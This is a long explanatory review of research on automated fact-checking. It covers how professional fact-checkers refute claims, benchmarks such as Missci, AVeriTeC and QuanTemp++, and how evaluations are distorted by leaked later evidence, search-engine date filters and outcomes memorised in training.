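*Local counter-evidence* undermines the reasoning behind a claim. One false claim from 2021 was that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank and cash app accounts in 2022. It came from a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation doesn't contradict the claim, so it can't refute the claim on its own. It becomes counter-evidence only once the fact-checker knows that the claimant was relying on it. Glockner and colleagues call this knowledge the *source guarantee*, the assurance that a piece of evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's reason for making the claim. To get it, fact-checkers usually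 need context, such as who posted the claim, where, and what they linked to.

Local counter-evidence has a logical weakness because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Showing that someone misread a law removes a reason to believe their claim, so its probability returns to what it was before they spoke. Suppose the claim started at 2%, and hearing it from an apparently informed person multiplied its odds by five, raising the probability to 9%. If that person turns out to have misread the law, the probability returns to 2%, and "false" is a reasonable verdict. But if the claim started at 50%, hearing it raised the probability to 83%, and discovering the misreading only returns it to 50%, so it would be a mistake to call the claim "refuted". Local counter-evidence therefore justifies a verdict of "false" only for claims that were already unlikely. Many viral claims are, which is probably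 why the method works well for fact-checkers.

### What 100 fact-checks relied on

Glockner and colleagues read fact-checks of 100 false or mostly false claims, 50 from PolitiFact and 50 from Snopes, to see how often fact-checkers relied on each kind of evidence. Half of the claims predate 2019 and half are from 2020 and 2021. They set aside 25 claims that a text-based program could not be expected to handle, such as doctored images and scam websites, and identified the main strategy behind each of the other 75 verdicts.

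| Main strategy | Claims | Share of the 75 | Needs the source guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global counter-evidence | 20 | 27% | No |
| Local counter-evidence | 35 | 47% | Yes |
| Showing that the claimant's source is not credible | 14 | 19% | Yes |
| Pointing out that no trusted evidence supports the claim | 5 | 7% | No |
| Other (expert statements alone) | 1 | 1% | No |

Of the 75 verdicts, 49 depended on knowing where the claim came from. For example, the claim that a terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin came from a satirical article, which is not a credible source. The five verdicts based on a lack of support are arguments from silence.

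With only 75 claims, the share refuted by global counter-evidence could be between about 18% and 38% from sampling error alone. (Glockner and colleagues also give the share as 20% of all 100 claims, including the 25 they had set aside.) They had to use some judgment to choose one main strategy per claim, although two of them agreed on nine out of ten claims in a pilot. Two American organisations had chosen these claims for fact-checking, and the United States has plentiful official records. Global counter-evidence may well be rarer in places with fewer such records.

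It is hard to tell from a claim which strategy will refute it. The claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate seems checkable against official statistics, but no comparable statistics existed. The fact-checkers instead rejected it because it relied on a decade-old document from the US aid agency. Global counter-evidence can also take a lot of work to assemble. Refuting the claim that illegal immigration wasn't on anybody's mind until Donald Trump raised it when announcing his candidacy meant finding the date of the announcement and comparing how often people had mentioned the subject before and after. So a program that can use only global counter-evidence would probably refute fewer claims than the 20 in the table.

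### The circle

Glockner and colleagues argue that a program searching for the claimant's source with only the text of the claim faces a circular problem. Their clearest example is a claim that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was really about gas extraction. Suppose a program finds an accurate report of the gas protest. If the claim is true, there were two protests and the report is irrelevant. If the claim is false, the report describes the protest that the claimant misdescribed, and it refutes the claim. The program therefore has to establish that the claim is false before it can identify the report as counter-evidence, but it needs the counter-evidence to establish that the claim is false.

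Glockner and colleagues see two solutions. The program can find global counter-evidence, or it can identify the claim's source from something other than the claim's content, such as a link in the original post.

The reasoning seems less circular than this for some claims, because their wording can indicate where they came from. "Half a million", "sharks" and "vaccine" occur together in the Shark Allies estimate, and the Facebook post is unlikely to have arrived at the same combination independently. A program could infer the source from this match without assuming that the claim is true or false. Nguyen did much the same, writing that the group's statement "seems to be the basis" of the claim. In practice, then, the source guarantee is often a confident guess. Such a guess is much harder for the Dutch protest, because many events match the words "protest" and "Holland".

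### Programs that look for the faulty step

As of 2022, datasets included the claimant's own source only for true claims. *Missci* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) partly fills this gap with 184 false health claims that each misrepresent a real scientific publication. One is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The study it misrepresents found that a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection of cell cultures by the coronavirus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. Inferring the claim from this study requires false assumptions, such as that a result in cells carries over to people.

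For each gap in a claim's reasoning, Missci gives the model the claim, the true finding that inspired it, and the detail from the study that exposes the gap. The model must then state the false assumption that bridges the gap and classify it as one of nine fallacies. GPT-4's first choice of fallacy was an accepted one for 32% of the gaps, and for at least one gap in 57% of the 154 test claims. Random guessing would score 26% on the second measure, because most claims have several gaps. These scores probably understate how well GPT-4 did, because the fallacy types overlap and the annotators often disagreed about them. Glockner and colleagues read a sample of its answers and judged that 67% to 87% of the assumptions bridged the gap, depending on the prompt.

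Missci is still much easier than checking a new claim, because it provides the source and takes the crucial detail from a fact-checker's explanation of what went wrong. A follow-up, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024), replaced these explanations with passages from the studies. The share of claims for which GPT-4 Turbo found at least one correct fallacy fell from around 60% to between 44% and 50%.

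In the follow-up, Glockner and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for a plain verdict on 84 of the false claims. With no evidence, it called 3.6% of them true. When it also had the relevant passages from the misused study, it called 27.4% of them true, and the share it called false fell from 68% to 34%. The share of true claims it accepted rose only from 50% to 55%. GPT-4 probably did well without evidence partly because its training data included fact-checks, which would not exist for a new claim. Smaller models trained to check scientific claims did worse, accepting 37% to 56% of the false ones. A program that finds the source but doesn't check whether it supports the claim may therefore judge false claims less accurately than it would without the source, because people cite studies that appear to support them.

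Asking a model to look for fallacies does not solve this by itself. In preliminary experiments, language models found fallacies in 85% to 99% of the false claims, but also in 78% to 99% of the true ones. Even at the most favourable ends of these ranges, finding a fallacy would multiply the odds that a claim is false by less than 1.3. The models were asked which fallacy applied, not whether there was one, so a better prompt might help. All these models are also old by late-2026 standards, and current ones may read a study far more carefully.

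A more recent approach gives models the working methods of fact-checkers. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) turns the published guidelines of the news agency AFP into instructions that a model can consult while it searches and judges, such as how to trace original sources, assess credibility and check whether two sources are independent. On 491 claims from AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.8% with GPT-4o and from 73.9% to 76.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. Most of the gain came from using the instructions during the search.

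This result is encouraging but modest, and because Chen and colleagues tested the instructions together, it is unclear how much of it comes from tracing sources. Results were also poor on some verdicts, which overall accuracy does not show. GPT-4o's F1 score, averaged across the four possible verdicts so that rare ones count as much as common ones, was only 50%.

### New claims that old facts refute

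Some new claims are easy to refute because they conflict with older facts. On 20 November 2025, a Facebook post claimed that Barron Trump, the US president's youngest son, had told a gala in Palm Beach that he would run for the Senate as soon as he graduated. It also said the hashtag #Barron2028 was trending worldwide. Schenk (2025), in *Fact Check*, an article for the website Lead Stories, pointed out that senators must be at least 30. Barron Trump was born on 20 March 2006, so he would be 22 when a senator elected in 2028 took office. The age rule dates from 1787, and a language model could know both the rule and his birth date from its training. It could therefore reject a 2028 Senate run without any information about November 2025.

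The age rule shows that Barron Trump could not take a Senate seat after the 2028 election, but he could still have announced a run at 19. Schenk relied on other evidence to show that he had not. A Google News search found no report of a Senate run, and a search on X found only four posts with the hashtag since his 19th birthday, none of which mentioned the Senate. This lack of coverage was strong evidence because the post had claimed enormous publicity, with news broadcasts "screaming in all caps". Schenk also traced the story to a Vietnamese operation that mass-produces fake news.

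The general method is to work out what else would have to be true if the claim were true, and check that. It works whenever a new claim has a consequence that older records can contradict. The table above suggests how often this happens. Global counter-evidence refuted 10 of the 36 claims from 2020 and 2021, although some of that evidence may have been new. For most of the others, a program would still have needed information about why someone made the claim.

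### Judging a claim by its wording

A program that can neither contradict a claim nor trace its source can still examine the wording. The Barron Trump post contained phrases like "the bomb that broke Washington in half", which would make most readers suspicious before they looked anything up. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing common persuasion strategies helps models and people judge claims they know little about.

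They began with 214,646 claims in 51 languages that 236 organisations fact-checked between 2019 and 2024. GPT-4o listed the persuasive tactics in each claim, and two researchers condensed these into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. The resulting briefing describes how common each group is and which groups tend to appear together. The full version adds a reminder that a persuasive tactic describes how someone communicates a claim, not whether the claim is true. For models, the reminder also says to assess plausibility separately from style.

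The test used 240 false claims and 40 true ones about eight events after October 2023, the training cutoff of GPT-4o-mini. The model played 50 US adults in turn and rated each claim's believability from 1 to 7. Guo and colleagues measured the gap between the model's average ratings for true and for false claims.

Without a briefing, the gap between true and false claims was 0.77 points. Asking the model to consider whether the claim was accurate did not change it. The reminder alone widened the gap to 1.00, the strategies alone to 1.61, and the full briefing to 2.06. With the full briefing, scores for true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69 and scores for false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63. The effect was slightly larger for the 108 false claims on which the model reported no reliable factual basis, where the full briefing widened the gap from 0.28 to 1.66.

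The chance that GPT-4o-mini rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one rose from 68% without a briefing to about 81% with the strategies. Adding the reminder made almost no further difference, so the reminder mostly spread the ratings further apart without making the model better at ranking the claims.

The reminder mattered much more for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. On false claims for which it reported no factual basis, its gap was 0.88 without a briefing, 1.96 with the full briefing, and 0.44 with the strategies but no reminder. The gap narrowed in that last case because the model's average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false claims did not fall. Judging claims by their wording carries this danger because people also use emotion and cite authorities when they are telling the truth.

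The briefing may encourage this mistake. It includes the statistic that appeals to authority appear in about 65% of the fact-checked claims, of which only 4% were rated true. Whether such an appeal is a warning sign also depends on how common it is in true statements that nobody checked. If it is equally common there, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the model should ignore it.

People benefited less than the models. In July 2026, 749 US adults each rated 20 of the claims. The full briefing widened the average gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but this was not statistically significant. The effect was 0.42 points on claims whose topic participants called unfamiliar (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and close to zero on familiar ones. Belief in true claims did not fall. The gain on unfamiliar claims is plausible but uncertain, because participants rated their familiarity after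 the briefing, and 15% of those assigned to the strategy briefings dropped out, compared with 8% of the others.

The main weakness of all these experiments is that GPT-4o wrote every false claim and none of the true ones, which the researchers compiled from news outlets and official sources. A judge could therefore have scored well by recognizing GPT-4o's style when it invents a story, even if people write falsehoods quite differently. The true and false claims were similar in length, but they could have differed in many other ways. A fairer test would also include true claims written by GPT-4o and false claims written by people. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only AI-generated misinformation.

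Another of their experiments suggests that human falsehoods could be harder to spot than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o wrote 2,000 more false claims, some using the playbook, and GPT-4o-mini rated their believability without a briefing. Claims written without the playbook averaged 2.68, and the most believable group averaged 2.94. Fact-checked claims that had circulated about the same events averaged 3.13.

The statistical precision also shows only that the result is stable for the model and claims tested. The 50 simulated adults are all the same model with different instructions, so their agreement does not show that the result would hold for events beyond the eight in the study.

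The claims discussed so far also show the limits of judging a claim by its wording. Wording would probably have exposed the Barron Trump post, but it would have helped little with the shark claim, which was a plain sentence with a number from a real estimate. It would also have counted against the reports of Nicolás Maduro's capture, which were true but sounded invented.

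## Evidence published after the claim

Anyone who looks up the shark claim today finds fact-checks that did not exist when the claim was new. A model tested on old claims can often read such articles. *Leaked evidence* is evidence that a model receives in a test but that did not exist until after the claim was checked or settled.

Evidence published after a claim is not necessarily leaked. On 2 March 2016, a fact-checker refuted the claim that Coca-Cola's "Share a Coke" campaign included a bottle for the Ku Klux Klan. Glockner and colleagues accept an article published four weeks later as fair evidence because it reports the same incident without drawing on the fact-check or any new event. A stricter standard, *point-in-time evidence*, excludes everything published after the claim. That rules out the Coca-Cola article, as well as anything published between a claim and its fact-check, which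 the fact-checker could have used. A model can therefore score lower under this standard even if it read no leaked evidence.

### How later knowledge gets in

Evidence published after a claim can leak the verdict most directly when it is the fact-check itself. In one dataset, the evidence for a false story that Google Earth had found a stranded woman's SOS signal on a desert island begins "The Truth: The story is a hoax". In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and Yan (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Supplying PolitiFact's own summaries raised the models' macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the labels, by 233% on average. Ordinary web search brought only moderate gains, even though the fact-checks were online, so a model does not always find or use a leak that is available to it. Such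 summaries are a good tool for claims that someone has already checked.

Blocking fact-checking sites does not block copies of their work on other sites. For example, a Pinterest page repeated that the story of the country singer Merle Haggard leaving his estate to an LGBT group was "fake news". A list of blocked sites would not normally include Pinterest.

Later reporting can also settle a claim without fact-checkers. A fact-check of 5 April 2018 refuted the claim that Khloé Kardashian had given birth over Easter. She gave birth on 12 April, and Glockner and colleagues count reports of the birth as leaked evidence. Such leaks can even lower a model's score when a false claim later comes true, because the new evidence supports a claim that is still labeled false in the answer key. Glockner and colleagues found five such cases among 100 false claims whose evidence they read closely.

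Some pages have an old date but include newer content. The website *Missile Threat* published a page of missile launches in 2017 and kept adding to it until at least 2023. A news article from 2016 may be unchanged except for a box of related headlines, which the site fills with current stories. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of historical share prices, whose address and indexed date stay the same while its table extends to the present.

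The subtlest way for later evidence to leak in is through a search engine's choice of pages. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched Google for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. All of those pages could be old, but a search engine in 2018 might not have shown them for a city of that size. They present this as a strong hypothesis, since nobody can rerun Google as it was in 2018.

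Search queries can carry hindsight in the same way. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, gathered evidence for their dataset, QuanTemp++, with queries that a language model wrote after reading the fact-check. In their worked example, the claim is that Narendra Modi broke election rules by addressing a rally, and one of the queries mentions the "silence period" before voting, the rule that decided the matter. A program given only the claim would have had to identify that rule itself.

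### An early measurement

Glockner and colleagues measured leaks in MultiFC, a 2019 dataset whose builders took claims from 26 fact-checking organisations and searched Google for evidence on each. They examined 16,244 claims that fact-checkers had found false or misleading. Their program flagged any search result that came from a known fact-checking site or contained a telltale phrase such as "hoax" or "fact-check". It flagged at least one result for 11,267 claims, which they report as 69.7%. (The division gives 69.4%.)

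They also checked the patterns by hand. Of 100 claims with flagged results, 97 had a leak, and of 100 claims without flagged results, 32 had a leak that the patterns had missed. Correcting for both errors puts the true share of claims with a leak at about 77%. Of the 68 claims in the second sample that had no leak, only 5 had evidence refuting any part of the claim. This fits their finding that fact-checkers often have no global counter-evidence.

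To test whether a model would use the leaks, researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict PolitiFact's six ratings from the search results without the claim. Its macro-F1 was 59.7 on the 2,111 test claims with flagged leaks and 22.1 on the 606 without.

These are two different sets of claims, so some of the gap could come from differences in their labels. Of the Snopes claims in the same study, 73% of those with leaks were rated "false", compared with 56% of those without, so a program that always answered "false" would have been right more often on the claims with leaks. PolitiFact's ratings are more evenly spread, but the mix also differed, with "Pants on Fire" making up 12% of the claims with leaks and 6% of the rest.

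Glockner and colleagues controlled for the label mix with 2,103 PolitiFact claims that had both kinds of search result. They gave the model only the leaked results for each claim, then only the others, so the labels were identical in both runs. Macro-F1 was 58.5 with the leaked results and 25.9 with the others, so the label mix explains very little of the original gap.

The same comparison on Snopes showed almost no difference in macro-F1, which was 25.8 with leaks and 26.0 without. But with leaked results the model recognised 94% of the false claims instead of 74%, and only 14% of the true ones instead of 33%. It had apparently learned to treat signs of a fact-check as evidence that a claim was false.

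The low PolitiFact score without leaks is partly due to BERT's training. Most of the claims it was trained on had leaks, so it learned to rely on them, and a model trained on clean evidence might have done better. Still, a version given only the claim scored 29.5 on the same 2,103 claims, higher than the model given the clean results. BERT's scores are mainly of historical interest now, but a current model would presumably interpret "the story is a hoax" at least as well.

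### Removing the verdict from the evidence

Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, tried to remove the leaks by hand. They started from 3,000 PolitiFact articles, and annotators deleted sentences that revealed the verdict or interpreted the facts, such as "but this photo doesn't show it". They then dropped 18 claims that the remaining text could not settle and named the resulting dataset of 2,982 claims Politi-Fact-Only.

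Shukla and colleagues report that the cleaning lowered language models' macro-F1 by 22% on average. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the loss ranged from 11 points for Mistral-7B to 39 for Gemma-2-9B among the three small models they compared, and small changes to the prompt could also move F1 scores by up to 10 points.

The cleaned articles still contain a good deal of hindsight. For a claim that a photo showed a pile-up in Eminence, Indiana, the cleaned text names the photographer and says that the photo shows a crash in Fort Worth, Texas, a year earlier. Those facts existed when the claim appeared, but a fact-checker had to find them and recognise that they mattered. The drop therefore measures how much models gain from being told the conclusion when they already have the fact-checker's findings.

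The annotators could not remove every cue without losing context that readers need. They cut 25% of the text for false claims and 10% for true ones, which suggests that fact-checkers explain more when they reject a claim. The amount of commentary in the uncleaned articles could therefore have been a clue to the verdict.

### Putting dates on AVeriTeC's evidence

Lu and Setiawan ran the experiment that separates evidence by date. AVeriTeC stores its evidence as answers to questions about each claim. Each answer links to its source page and to a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, but there is no reliable record of when the source was published. Lu and Setiawan tried to date each of the 5,565 answers attached to supported or refuted claims, checking the live page first and then the archived copy.

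| Best available date | Share of answers | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the web address | 9.6% | Kept if no later than the claim |
| Publication date in the page's metadata | 28.8% | Kept if no later than the claim |
| Some other date on the page | 1.7% | Kept if no later than the claim |
| Date of the archived copy only | 40.5% | Kept only if the copy is no later than the claim |
| None | 19.4% | Dropped |

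The archive rule treats copies made before and after the claim differently because only an earlier copy proves that the page already existed when the claim was made. The archive may have first saved a page years after it appeared, so a later copy doesn't show when the page was published.

They then gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weights model from Alibaba, each claim with the five most relevant remaining answers and asked whether the claim was supported or refuted. They repeated this without the dating rule. In both conditions they had already removed evidence from fact-checking sites, so the experiment doesn't measure the most direct kind of leak.

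On 2,513 claims, accuracy was 78.2% with point-in-time evidence and 84.4% with all the evidence, a difference of 6.3 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.8). Accuracy with no evidence was 75.3%, so the evidence that passed the dating rule added about 3 points and the evidence that failed it added about 6 more. A separate test in the same paper indicates that the model also memorized some outcomes during training, but memorization does not seem to explain this gap, because the gap in macro-F1 grew from 7.9 points to 9.0 when Lu and Setiawan told the model to rely only on the evidence.

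The 6.3 points combine two quite different situations:

| Claims | Number | Point-in-time evidence | All evidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dated earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some dated earlier evidence found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

For the 1,361 claims in the top row, the model had nothing to read in one condition and up to five answers in the other, so that comparison mostly shows the value of having evidence. For the other 1,152 claims, the model had evidence in both conditions, so the 3.1-point difference is closer to the effect of hindsight.

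Lu and Setiawan call the 3.1 points an upper bound on hindsight, because the dating rule also removed pages that were old but undated. This seems right for those 1,152 claims but not for the whole set. Some of the 9.0-point gain in the other group could also come from hindsight, and nobody can say how much without knowing when those pages appeared. Overall, hindsight could account for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the 6.3 points.

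Errors also occur in the opposite direction. When a page had several equally trustworthy dates, the researchers used the earliest, so a page that its owner has edited since that date would count as old. They did not check a sample of the dates by hand.

### Why an empty evidence set does not mean there was no evidence

The dating rule left no evidence for 54% of the claims, mainly because web pages are hard to date. The figure therefore does not mean that more than half of the claims were impossible to research when people made them.

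With the rule switched off, 7.7% of the evidence the model read came from pages with a trustworthy date after the claim. Another 60% came from pages with no date or with only an archive copy made too late. So only about one ninth of the evidence the rule removed was demonstrably later than the claim. AVeriTeC has about two answers per claim on average, so losing two pages to missing dates is enough to leave a typical claim with no evidence.

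Of the pages with a trustworthy date, 81% were dated no later than the claim. If the undated pages were similar, most of the claims with empty sets would have had some earlier evidence. But they may differ, since many undated pages are social media posts or behind paywalls. Coverage also varied with how easy the pages were to date. In AVeriTeC's training set, 45% of the claims kept at least one answer, compared with 63% in its development set, where the claims are more recent and Lu and Setiawan could recover more dates.

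### Why QuanTemp++ showed almost no effect

In the same comparison on QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims about numbers and dates, accuracy differed by only 0.05 points. The difference was small because V and colleagues had restricted every search to pages from before the claim and removed results from more than 150 fact-checking sites. As a result, 91% of the evidence that the model would have read without Lu and Setiawan's dating rule also passed the rule, and for 70% of the claims the model read exactly the same evidence in both conditions. With so little difference between the conditions, the experiment was unlikely to find a large effect, even if later evidence strongly affects the model's accuracy.

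The QuanTemp++ evidence may not be as clean as these figures suggest. Lu and Setiawan took many of its dates from the search results. Those dates presumably come from the same records the search engine used to restrict results by date, so a page with a wrong date would pass both checks.

### Audits of search-engine date filters

In 2025, Paleka and colleagues collected examples of date restrictions failing. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to between January and September of that year. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. The examples are convincing, but they do not show how common the problem is.

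In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return pages containing later information. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, they collected about 100 pages through Google, with the date filter set to before the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

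| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41% | 55% |

On 134 pages that people also rated, the model gave the same score 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. Leaks were more common for older questions, which is a problem for old benchmarks. On Google, 27% of the pages for questions from 2025 contained later information, compared with 46% for 2021, probably because site owners had had more time to edit those pages.

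In one of their examples, the question was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. A forecaster could infer the answer by an argument from silence, which would undermine the test, and a filter that looks for statements about the outcome would not catch the timeline.

The leaks made the forecasts much more accurate. El Lahib and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always saying 50%. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than guessing and about the same as with no pages. It scored 0.108 with only the pages that contained major clues or the answer.

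This comparison overstates how much a leak would help in an ordinary test. It covers only 93 questions, all chosen because at least one page gave the answer, and the model read the leaky pages without the clean ones that would normally surround them. On average, 2.6 of the roughly 100 pages per question gave the answer. A program that read five of those pages at random would have about a 12% chance of seeing at least one that gave the answer, although search engines may well rank such pages near the top.

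Forecasting questions also differ from most claims in that their answers do not exist at the cutoff. A claim about a past event may already have good evidence for or against it, so a leak could add less. But fact-checking datasets use the same kind of filter, and it would work no better for claims than for questions.

### Leak classifiers

The usual fix is to have a second language model read each search result and discard any that contain information from after the claim. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses this method as one of four defences. The others are the search engine's date filter, a limit on the dates that other tools can look up, and a block on websites that post the answers.

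*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much adding a classifier to a date filter changes models' scores. It tested four models on 300 questions about events from March to September 2026, all after the models' recorded knowledge cutoffs. GLM-5 scored 45.5 out of 100 without search, 72.5 with the date filter alone, and 56.1 with the classifier added. The other three models also scored lowest without search and highest with the date filter alone, and the classifier lowered their scores by 13 to 15 points. The best and worst of 27 model configurations in the main benchmark were 11 points apart, so in such tests the choice of filter can affect scores more than the choice of model.

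Leakage accounts for only part of that drop. The classifier kept only 40% to 43% of the search results, and it discarded some material that a forecaster is entitled to read, such as speculation and schedules of future events. The date filter alone probably overstates the models' forecasting ability, while the stricter filter may understate it somewhat.

An audit of 10,000 search results that had passed the filter found 137 (1.37%) that still revealed later facts. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others. The risk per question is higher because a model may read several results. If it runs all four permitted searches and eight results pass the filter, the chance that at least one contains a leak is about 10%, assuming leaks are spread evenly.

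The classifier's inputs also matter. Ma and colleagues give it only the search result and the cutoff date. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* also gives it the question and the correct answer, which should help it recognise results that reveal the answer. But Ma and colleagues point out that it may then discard legitimate early evidence because that evidence pointed to the correct answer. In fact-checking, this would remove pages that a good judge should have found when the claim was made.

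Classifiers cannot restore the earlier version of an edited page. Paleka and colleagues note that when a publisher has corrected a misleading article, discarding the article removes the leak but also prevents a mistake that the model might have made from reading the original version at the time.

### Frozen archives

A frozen archive is a collection of pages saved before the outcome was known, so it contains no later edits or updated sidebars. However, the search that selects pages from the archive can still reflect later information. One forecasting benchmark from 2025 ranks results with live Google search and then returns only those in its archive, so Google's current ranking still affects what the model reads. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word matching or with an older model, and accept that this may find much worse evidence. El Lahib and colleagues also recommend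 frozen archives, but did not test whether they work.

Archives also help much less with old claims, because they hold only what someone saved in time. In Lu and Setiawan's experiment, 1,337 claims still had some point-in-time evidence, and only 27 of them depended on an archived copy to prove that a page was old enough. For new claims, a test-builder can save the search results in their ranked order on the day the claim appears, then wait for the outcome. This avoids the problems of both edited pages and later rankings, but the saving has to start before anyone knows which claims will be settled.

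## Outcomes remembered from training

A *memorised outcome* is a model's knowledge, acquired in training, of how a claim turned out. A model trained in 2024 has probably processed news reports and fact-checks about claims from 2020 and retained some of their content. Point-in-time evidence keeps later documents out of the test but does not remove this knowledge, so the model can still call a 2020 claim false because its training data included the verdict.

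Memorised outcomes are harder to detect than leaked pages, which an evaluator can find and delete, because researchers have to infer memorisation from the model's answers.

### Hiding the names

Lu and Setiawan looked for memorised outcomes by hiding the names in claims. They gave Qwen3-14B 2,554 AVeriTeC claims (819 supported and 1,735 refuted) without evidence. The model judged each claim as written, then a copy in which software had replaced people, places, dates and other named things with placeholders. Names help a model connect a claim to an event in its training data, so a model that relies on memory should do much worse without them, while one that judges the content should do about as well.

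| | Original claims | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True claims called true (recall on true claims) | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| False claims called false (recall on false claims) | 84.6% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |

Hiding the names barely changed the model's accuracy because two large changes nearly cancelled out. The model correctly judged about 238 fewer true claims and about 158 more false ones, a net loss of about 80. Its accuracy was then almost exactly what it would have been if the model had called every claim false.

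The model's confidence that the rapper Kanye West was running for US president in 2020 fell from 100% to 0% when the names were hidden. But the masked claim was only that some rapper was running for president of some country, which is usually false, so the lower confidence is reasonable whether or not the model remembered the election. Confidence fell just as far for the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine. The software had labeled COVID-19 as a person, so the masked claim was about a vaccine to fight somebody.

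### Is GPT-2-XL a fair control?

Hiding names removes information, which makes any claim harder to judge. To see how much of the drop this caused, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, which is too old to have memorised the outcomes of 97.5% of the claims. Its recall on true claims rose from 39.4% to 68.6% when the names were hidden, whereas Qwen3-14B's fell. They conclude that memorised outcomes caused most of Qwen3-14B's drop.

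Hiding names lowered Qwen3-14B's average confidence that a claim was true by 28 percentage points on true claims but only 9 on false ones. If hiding names simply pushed each model towards its favourite answer, it should have affected true and false claims equally. GPT-2-XL's confidence rose by about 9 points on both. Microsoft's phi-4, another recent model, behaved like Qwen3-14B, with recall on true claims falling from 27.7% to 3.9%.

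The main objection is that GPT-2-XL is too weak to be a good control. Its accuracy on the original claims was 60.6%, lower than it would have scored by calling every claim false. This implies that it called about 29% of the false claims true, compared with 39% of the true ones, a difference of 10 points. For Qwen3-14B the difference was 27 points, and hiding the names cut it to 7. GPT-2-XL could hardly tell true claims from false ones even with the names visible, so its accuracy had little room to drop. Lu and Setiawan acknowledge that a control would prove nothing if it showed no drop only because it performed badly.

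Names also let a model draw on legitimate older knowledge. Kanye West, for example, had announced in 2015 that he would run in 2020. A capable model trained only on text from before 2018 might have called the claim true for that reason, and hiding the name would have removed the clue. A better control would be a model about as capable as Qwen3-14B whose training data stop before 2020. Until someone runs that test, the result shows that these models depend heavily on names and that accuracy scores don't reveal this. Memorised outcomes probably explain much of the dependence, but the exact share is unknown.

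Lu and Setiawan also tried to remove the memorised outcomes. They trained a small classifier on Qwen3-14B's internal representation of each claim and its evidence, then measured how well a separate program could predict a description of the outcome from what the classifier used. Penalising the classifier for keeping such information helped little. Compressing the representation from eight numbers to two worked better, cutting the measured leakage by about 73% while macro-F1 fell from 60.7% to 57.7%. Some leakage remained even with a single number. Part of it may just reflect the verdict, since 41% of the outcome descriptions contained wording that could reveal it.

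### Are claims from after the cutoff really new?

The obvious remedy is to test models only on claims made after their training cutoff. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) built the *VeriTaS* benchmark for this purpose. It gains 1,000 claims every quarter, and they consider only the latest quarter's claims generally suitable for a reliable test.

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng et al., 2026) examines whether such claims are as new to the models as their dates suggest. It tests six models on 901 English claims published between October and December 2025. Four of the models have stated cutoffs, and the latest is August 2025, for GPT-5.2. The cutoffs of the other two, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, are unknown.

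To detect stored knowledge, they asked each model to write a fact-checking article about the claim without searching. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the statements of evidence from this article and from the one that professional fact-checkers had published. A program paired the two sets of statements to make their total similarity as high as possible:

$$s=\frac{1}{|E|}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(\tilde e,\,e)\in M} f(\tilde e,e).$$

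Here $E$ is the set of statements from the professional article, $M$ is a pairing that uses each statement at most once, and $f$ is the similarity of two statements. Dividing by $|E|$ lowers the score if the model leaves out evidence that the fact-checkers used. He and colleagues calculated $s$ with one measure of shared wording and two of shared meaning, and flagged a claim as potentially contaminated if $s$ passed the threshold on all three.

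They then ran each model inside the same fact-checking system, with web search, and compared its macro-F1 on flagged and other claims.

| Model | Claims flagged | Macro-F1, flagged | Macro-F1, others | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.09% | 57.68% | 52.81% | 4.87 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.09% | 61.22% | 49.88% | 11.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.31% | 54.79% | 52.57% | 2.22 (not significant) |
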